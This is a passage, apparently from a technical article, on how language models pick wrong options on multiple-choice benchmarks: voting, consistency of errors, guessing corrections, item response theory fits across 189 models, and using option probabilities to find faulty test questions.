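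*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, by Utkarsh Bahuguna, suggests why. Bahuguna measured how much more probable the chosen letter was than the next-best letter in 12,672 answers by Qwen2.5-7B. Across all questions, this gap was large slightly more often for right answers than for wrong ones, but the difference disappeared when he compared answers to the same question. Even a minority answer's letter was typically hundreds of millions of times as probable as the next, because the model had already settled on it in its reasoning. Weighting votes by the letter's probability therefore doesn't help, since a vote chooses between answers to the same question. Bahuguna cites later work on reasoning models that may have found a better signal. When the researchers cut off a chain of reasoning and had the model finish it again, correct chains led back to their original answer more often than wrong ones.

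Bahuguna's main result is that voting lowers accuracy on most GPQA questions, but it also raised total accuracy. With 64 answers per question, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the 198 questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Total accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama because some of the gains were much bigger than the losses, like the rise from 40% to 99% in the earlier voting example. When a model gets only about a third of the questions right, its most frequent answer to a question is usually wrong, so it is not surprising that voting lowers accuracy on most questions.

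The same experiment shows that when a model knows little, agreement among its answers may be only weak evidence that they are correct. The table sorts questions by the share of answers that match the most common one.

| Agreement | Qwen2.5-7B, majority right | Llama-3-8B, majority right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% to under 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to under 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

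High agreement was a useful sign that an answer was correct for Qwen, but not for Llama, whose single answers were barely more accurate than guessing. Llama's bottom figure comes from only 35 questions, too few to show that agreement was misleading.

### What a wrong consensus consists of

When 45 of 50 answers agree on Eli, the model may have a 90% chance of choosing Eli each time, or its preference may vary between batches, so that one batch of 50 mostly gives Eli and another mostly Gus. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*.

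For each batch whose majority answer was wrong, they used the model's other batches on the same question to estimate how often it chose each answer. They then simulated batches of independent answers with those probabilities and compared the agreement in simulated batches with wrong majorities to the agreement in the real ones. If the other batches suggest a 70% chance of Eli, the simulated agreement will be about 70%. If the real agreement is 95%, the simulation leaves 25 percentage points, or about a quarter of the real agreement, unexplained.

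| Models | Test | Agreement explained by a fixed preference on each question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 family | GPQA | 81% to 93% |
| GPT-4.1 family | AIME | 59% to 78% |
| Five open models | GPQA and AIME | 100% to 106% |

Values above 100% come from estimating the probabilities from few batches. The result for the open models is close to what we should expect, because the researchers sent them the same prompt each time, and separate calls with the same prompt and settings are independent draws from one distribution. The GPT-4.1 answers came from the student audit described earlier, in which the students wrote their own prompts. Different prompts can produce different preferences, which could explain the lack of agreement even if GPT-4.1 has no special property. Zhang's team acknowledges that its data can't separate the effect of the type of model from the effect of how the answers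 were collected.

The simulation also suggests that general letter preferences explain little of the agreement on GPQA. It accounted for only 43% to 55% of that agreement when errors fell evenly on the wrong options, and only slightly more when it used one average letter preference for the whole test. The preference that produces a wrong consensus therefore differs from question to question, as we would expect if content causes it. The simulation can't show whether a particular preference comes from a tempting distractor, a misconception in the training data or a faulty answer key.

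### Evidence that wrong answers vary more

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion about reasoning. They divided each model's error into *bias*, the part due to its average answer being wrong, and *variance*, the part due to its answers changing. They sampled at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models. On questions that took longer reasoning, variance made up a larger share of the error. Within a single question, the longer half of the answers also varied more than the shorter half, although accuracy was similar.

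This is consistent with the experiment with reasoning on and off, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose a model gives the right answer, Gus, half the time and the wrong answer, Eli, the other half. All its wrong answers match, so the collision among them is 1. But variance still accounts for half of its error, measured by squared distance. A model that always answers Eli also has a collision of 1, but it has no variance.

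The comparisons also differ, since one switches reasoning on and the other picks out cases where a model happened to reason for an unusually long time. When Hägele's team gave models a larger reasoning budget, variance made up a slightly smaller share of the error for every model except Sonnet 4. This finding fits Althoubi's results better.

As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent, in line with what Tan and colleagues found for factual questions. Their errors on the hardest questions became less consistent, although that trend was noisy.

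*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) found that models' wrong answers often had higher entropy than their right ones. The researchers described soccer shootouts with strange rules, such as a point for every miss, and asked models who had won. The task takes only a little counting, but a model that follows the usual rules may name the wrong team. If the models had confidently applied the usual rules, their wrong answers might have had low entropy. The researchers conclude that the models were less confident when wrong and may have erred by chance.

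Their entropy comes from the probabilities of the tokens in a response, whereas semantic entropy comes from comparing repeated answers. The models were prompted to write out their reasoning, so most of those tokens were probably explanation. Bahuguna found that an average over a 600-token response carries almost no information about the answer token. A model can word its explanations hesitantly and still choose the same wrong team every time.

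The shootouts were also easy, with most models right more than 90% of the time. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini missed at most nine of 100 matches under any set of rules when the prompt contained no worked examples. With so few errors, the average for wrong answers can depend on a handful of miscounts, and we would expect occasional miscounts to vary.

Even if the same pattern held for repeated answers, many errors could still be self-consistent. In the finance experiment, wrong answers varied more than right ones on average, but most of them hardly varied. Consistency was low for 40% of the wrong answers, compared with 7% of the right ones.

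## What the choice among wrong options adds to a score

Accuracy depends on how many questions a model gets wrong, not on which wrong options it picks. Two models that each miss 18 of 40 questions get the same score, even if one was guessing and the other chose the same tempting distractors every time. Researchers who study human tests have long tried to get more information from wrong answers, and some of their methods also work for language models.

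### Correcting a score for guessing

The classical correction tries to remove the points that a test-taker gained by luck. With R right answers, W wrong answers and K options per question, the corrected score is

R − W/(K − 1)

The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random among all the options (Frary, 1988, *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*). On four-option questions, a guesser gets about one right for every three wrong. Someone with 22 right and 18 wrong answers would therefore have guessed on 24 questions and got six right, so the corrected score is 22 − 18/3 = 16.

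Lord (1974) calls the assumption "usually totally implausible" in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*. A model can get the same 22 right answers in several ways. The last two columns show what we would expect if the model took the test again.

| How the model answers | Questions it knows | Questions it guesses | Missed questions that it misses again | Of those, same wrong option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
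| Knows the answer or guesses among four options | 16 | 24 | 75% | 33% |
| Can always rule out one distractor | 13 | 27 | 67% | 50% |
| Can always rule out two distractors | 4 | 36 | 50% | 100% |
| Knows 22 answers and gives stable wrong answers to the rest | 22 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The corrected score is 16 in every row. In the last row, the correction subtracts six points for lucky guesses that the model never made. In the two middle rows, the corrected score is higher than the number of answers the model knows, because ruling out distractors improves the odds of a guess. In Frary's example, someone who can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions can expect five right and ten wrong answers, which are worth 1⅔ points after the correction. We need a second run and a record of the options chosen to tell the four rows apart.

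The correction also can't change a ranking if everyone answers all N questions. W is then N − R, and the corrected score becomes (K·R − N)/(K − 1), which rises with R. Language models rarely leave a question blank, so correcting a leaderboard for guessing would normally leave its order unchanged. Dividing the corrected score by N gives the formula used earlier to estimate how many GPQA answers Gemma-3-12B knew, so that estimate depends on the same assumption about guessing.

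Public records of test results often leave out the chosen options. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LLM-Uncertainty-Bench* page covers 25 older models and 49,931 six-option questions. The models' scores for each option are public, but the lab's table records only a 1 or a 0 for each answer. Every question offers "I don't know" as option E, and a model that picks it when the key doesn't mark it correct gets the same 0 as one that picks a false statement. None of the 25 models got credit for a question about other films by Stanley Kubrick, although one option correctly says that he directed *The Shining*. If they all chose that option, the answer key is probably wrong, but the table doesn't show which option they chose.

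### A separate curve for each option

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. The simpler versions predict only whether an answer will be right. The *nominal response model*, which Bock (1972), in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability when responses are scored*, introduced, predicts which option a person will choose. Each option k has a slope a(k) and an intercept c(k), and a test-taker with ability θ chooses it with probability

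P(k) = exp(a(k)·θ + c(k)) / Σ exp(a(i)·θ + c(i))

This is the softmax formula again, with a(k)·θ + c(k) as the option's score. The intercept c(k) sets how attractive the option is to someone of average ability (θ = 0), and the slope a(k) sets how its score changes as ability rises.

Suppose that in the race puzzle the slopes are 1.5 for Gus, 0.5 for Eli, and −1 for Finn and Dana, and the intercepts are 0, 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The formula then gives these probabilities:

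| Ability θ | Gus (correct) | Eli | Finn | Dana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.5% | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| −1 | 4% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 0 | 20% | 55% | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 48% | 48% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most test-takers who choose Eli have middling ability and follow the first sentence about the race but not the second. A test-taker with θ = −1 is equally likely to choose Eli or Finn, but one with θ = 1 is 20 times as likely to choose Eli as Finn. Choosing Eli is therefore a sign of higher ability than choosing Finn, although both answers score zero.

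*Fisher information* measures how precisely an answer pins down a test-taker's ability. In Bock's model, the total is the information from knowing whether the answer was right, plus an extra amount from knowing which wrong option the person chose:

extra information = P(wrong) × variance of the slopes among wrong answers

For an average test-taker in the example, the right/wrong mark provides 0.35 units of information and the choice among wrong options adds 0.38, which more than doubles the total. At θ = 2, the mark provides 0.21 and the choice adds only 0.01, because strong test-takers make few mistakes and nearly all of those are "Eli". If every wrong option had the same slope, the choice among them would add no information at any ability.

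Bock found a similar pattern in real answers to twenty vocabulary questions. Using all the options gave substantially more precise ability estimates for people below the median, but made little difference for those above it.

The model is known to handle guessing poorly. In the table, the weakest test-takers choose Gus only 0.5% of the time, but blind guessers would do so 25% of the time. Penfield (2014), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*, points out that the curve for the correct option always falls toward zero at low ability, and that several later models add parameters for guessing. García-Pérez (2014), in *Multiple-Choice Tests*, raises the more basic objection that models of this type misestimate the information in a question, so some of the apparent gain from distractors may come from the model rather than the answers.

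### Option curves for 189 language models

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, applied Bock's approach to 189 language models and 31,554 questions from 14 tests, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The models were released between 2019 and May 2026, and those whose size was public had between 70 million and 235 billion parameters. With reasoning switched off, the team read the probability of every option letter at the first token of the reply, so each response was a full distribution over the options, which a person taking a test doesn't provide.

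Fei and colleagues expected language models to differ in ways that have little to do with ability, so they gave each one some extra parameters. *Sharpness*, s, multiplies all of a model's option scores, and d(k) is its preference for the position k. The option's score becomes

u(k) = s·(a(k)·θ + c(k) + d(k))

On questions that are too hard for the model, the formula gradually replaces this score with a fallback pattern, f(k), which depends only on the position:

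final score = (1 − G)·u(k) + G·f(k)

The weight G lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the gap between the question's difficulty and the model's ability.

To test the formula, the team hid a fifth of the model-question pairs at a time, fitted the parameters to the rest and predicted the hidden answers. Models that predict only whether an answer is right or wrong can't predict which wrong option is chosen, so the team divided their "wrong" probability among the wrong options according to how often other language models had chosen each one.

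| Statistical model | Correctly predicted right or wrong | Correctly predicted the chosen option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best right/wrong model | 82.3% | 64.3% |
| Bock's model, fitted to the probabilities | 81.6% | 65.7% |
| Bock's model, fitted to the top choices | 81.5% | 67.0% |
| Extended model | 84.0% | 70.7% |

The choice among wrong options is thus more predictable than each distractor's general popularity would suggest. However, less than half of the 6.4-point gain comes from Bock's option curves, and the rest from the extra parameters for each language model. Leaving out sharpness, position or fallback alone loses at most 0.3 points, but leaving out all three loses five. These three evidently overlap considerably, so a fitted position preference is not a clean measurement of a model's letter bias. The team also estimated these preferences statistically instead of reordering the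 options.

According to the fitted curves, knowing which distractor a model chose adds an average of 101% to a question's Fisher information, which would be worth as much as doubling the number of questions. The formula for the extra information can't give a negative result, so the positive gain on every test, which Fei's team emphasizes, is weak evidence. Estimation error may also inflate the 101%, because the slopes come from at most 189 models per question and random errors would make the distractors' slopes look more different than they are. The predictions of hidden answers are better evidence, since fitting noise would make those predictions worse.

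In another experiment, the team estimated each model's ability using only the questions it had answered incorrectly. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the ranking from all the information. Some of this agreement may come from which questions each model missed, since a model that misses only very hard questions is probably strong whichever distractors it chooses. The models also ranged from tiny to very large, which makes them easier to rank. Right/wrong marks alone gave a higher correlation, 0.979, so with this many questions the distractors could add little to the ranking.

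The choice among wrong options could be more useful in a short test. The team picked 41 especially informative questions, and the ranking from those had a Kendall correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from all 31,554. Ignoring ties, this means about 92% of model pairs came out in the same order.

The extended model's ability estimates also agreed fairly well with an outside measure, Arena.ai's ranking of language models, which is based on which of two replies people prefer. For the 48 language models in both data sets, the rank correlation with Arena was 0.920 for the extended model, 0.866 for plain accuracy, and 0.766 or 0.831 for Bock's original model, depending on how the team fitted it. Using the wrong options without allowing for the language models' other differences therefore produced a ranking that matched Arena's less closely than counting right answers did.

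The method needs comparable probabilities for the answer options, which rules out many of the leading commercial models. For some of the models tested, only the 20 most probable tokens were available, and the team assigned zero probability to any option missing from that list. The results cover only first-token answers without reasoning.

### Sharpness and the share SD

Comparing the share SDs of different models is risky because the models may differ in sharpness. Suppose a model gives four options scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 47.5%, 17.5%, 17.5% and 17.5%, with a share SD of 0.13. A second model has the same preferences but is four times as sharp, so its scores are 4, 0, 0 and 0. Its probabilities are 94.8% for the first option and 1.7% for each of the others, with a share SD of 0.40. Over 20 answers, the first model would pick the first option about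 9 or 10 times and the second model about 19 times, although neither has more information about the correct answer.

Multiplying the scores by four has the same effect as dividing the temperature by four. Two models set to the same temperature can therefore behave as if their temperatures were different.

A sharper model is also more consistent in its errors. In the race example, a model with θ = 0 picks Eli 55% of the time, but it would pick Eli 98% of the time if it were four times as sharp. A very sharp model may therefore appear to hold a firm false belief when it has only a mild preference.

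Higher ability has a different effect from greater sharpness. At θ = 1, Gus and Eli are tied at 48% each. Doubling the sharpness keeps them tied, at 50% each, but raising the ability to 2 puts Gus ahead by 73% to 27%. We can't separate the two effects from the spread of answers to a single question, but we can with many questions, because sharpness strengthens every existing preference, while ability changes which option the model prefers. Comparing one model's share SDs on different questions avoids most of this problem, as long as the settings stay the same.

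### Differences that one ability scale misses

Fei's team gives each model a single ability, and it lists this as a limitation. Other research shows how much a single number can hide. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analyzed whether 1,348 models were right or wrong on 5,761 questions from BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Their method places models and questions on a common map. For a given ability and difficulty, a model is more likely to answer a question correctly if the two are close together:

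log-odds of a right answer = ability + easiness − distance

The 250 questions of a navigation task formed two separate clusters on the map, one with the 145 questions whose answer is "No" and the other with the 105 whose answer is "Yes", although the method was not given the answers. Some models were evidently better at the "Yes" questions and others at the "No" questions.

Such differences can cancel out in a total score. Two versions of Mistral 7B got 109 and 113 right on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. One was about 30 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer was A, and the other was about 35 points more accurate when it was C. A preference for certain letters would produce this result, and in a separate test of 18 models, the clusters were indeed stronger when the researchers scored option letters instead of the options' text.

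Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained or lost from its tendency to do better on questions with particular answers. Removing this contribution moved one model up the ranking and another down by hundreds of places each, though their totals differed by only 14 right answers. The new ranking isn't necessarily fairer, because questions whose answer is "Yes" may differ in content from those whose answer is "No". If they do, the adjustment would remove some real ability along with the bias.

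### Using option probabilities to find faulty questions

Researchers can also use option probabilities to study the questions. Song and Park ran three small open models (Qwen-2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B) on 1,000 questions from each of four tests. For every question, they plotted the probability of the model's top choice against the *normalized residual entropy*, H. This is the normalized entropy described earlier, calculated only over the probability left for the other options, so H is 1 if they share it equally. When the race puzzle's scores are 3 for Gus, 2 for Eli, 1 for Finn and 0 for Dana, the top probability is 64% and H is 0.76. Multiplying all the scores by four would raise the top probability to 98% and lower H to 0.08.

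H also differs between models for reasons other than sharpness. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Gemma and Qwen were about equally accurate (85.3% and 86.5%) and gave their top choice nearly the same average probability (98% and 99%), but Gemma's average H was 0.75 and Qwen's was 0.32. With so little probability left over, H mostly reflects how a model divides the last 1% or 2%, which probably has little to do with the question.

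Song and Park therefore flagged individual questions by a different method, replacing the distractors with the names of unrelated cities. The race puzzle, for example, might offer Paris, Seoul, Gus and Tokyo. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 98.6% on MMLU and reached at least 98.5% on the other three tests. The models' original errors must have depended heavily on the content of the distractors, and any letter preference was too weak to matter when the answer was obvious. The new scores don't show that the models knew the answers, since choosing Gus over three cities doesn't require knowing who came second.

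Human reviewers then examined the 30 questions that still caused errors and rejected 21 as side effects of the method. Fifteen of these asked for the exception, such as which option is *not* part of an atom, so a city was a correct answer. In the other six, a city happened to fit, as Tokyo did in a question about where to try blowfish.

The reviewers judged nine questions possibly faulty. Three had a wrong answer key, and three used a story too vague to have a single right ending. In another, about the probability of rolling a three, software had turned the fractions into dates, so the correct answer appeared as "6-Jan" instead of 1/6. Two independent annotators agreed with the original labels on all of the double-checked questions from three of the tests. On the five from HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a story, one annotator agreed on only two and the other on four.

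Song and Park also compared their flags with the judgments of the experts who checked MMLU questions for MMLU-Redux. The two sets shared 373 questions, nine of which the experts had marked as flawed. The city test flagged two questions, both flawed. Adding the questions that GPT-4o mini judged unclear raised the number of flags to 11, of which four were correct. Nine flawed questions are too few to estimate rates precisely, but both versions of the test missed most of them.
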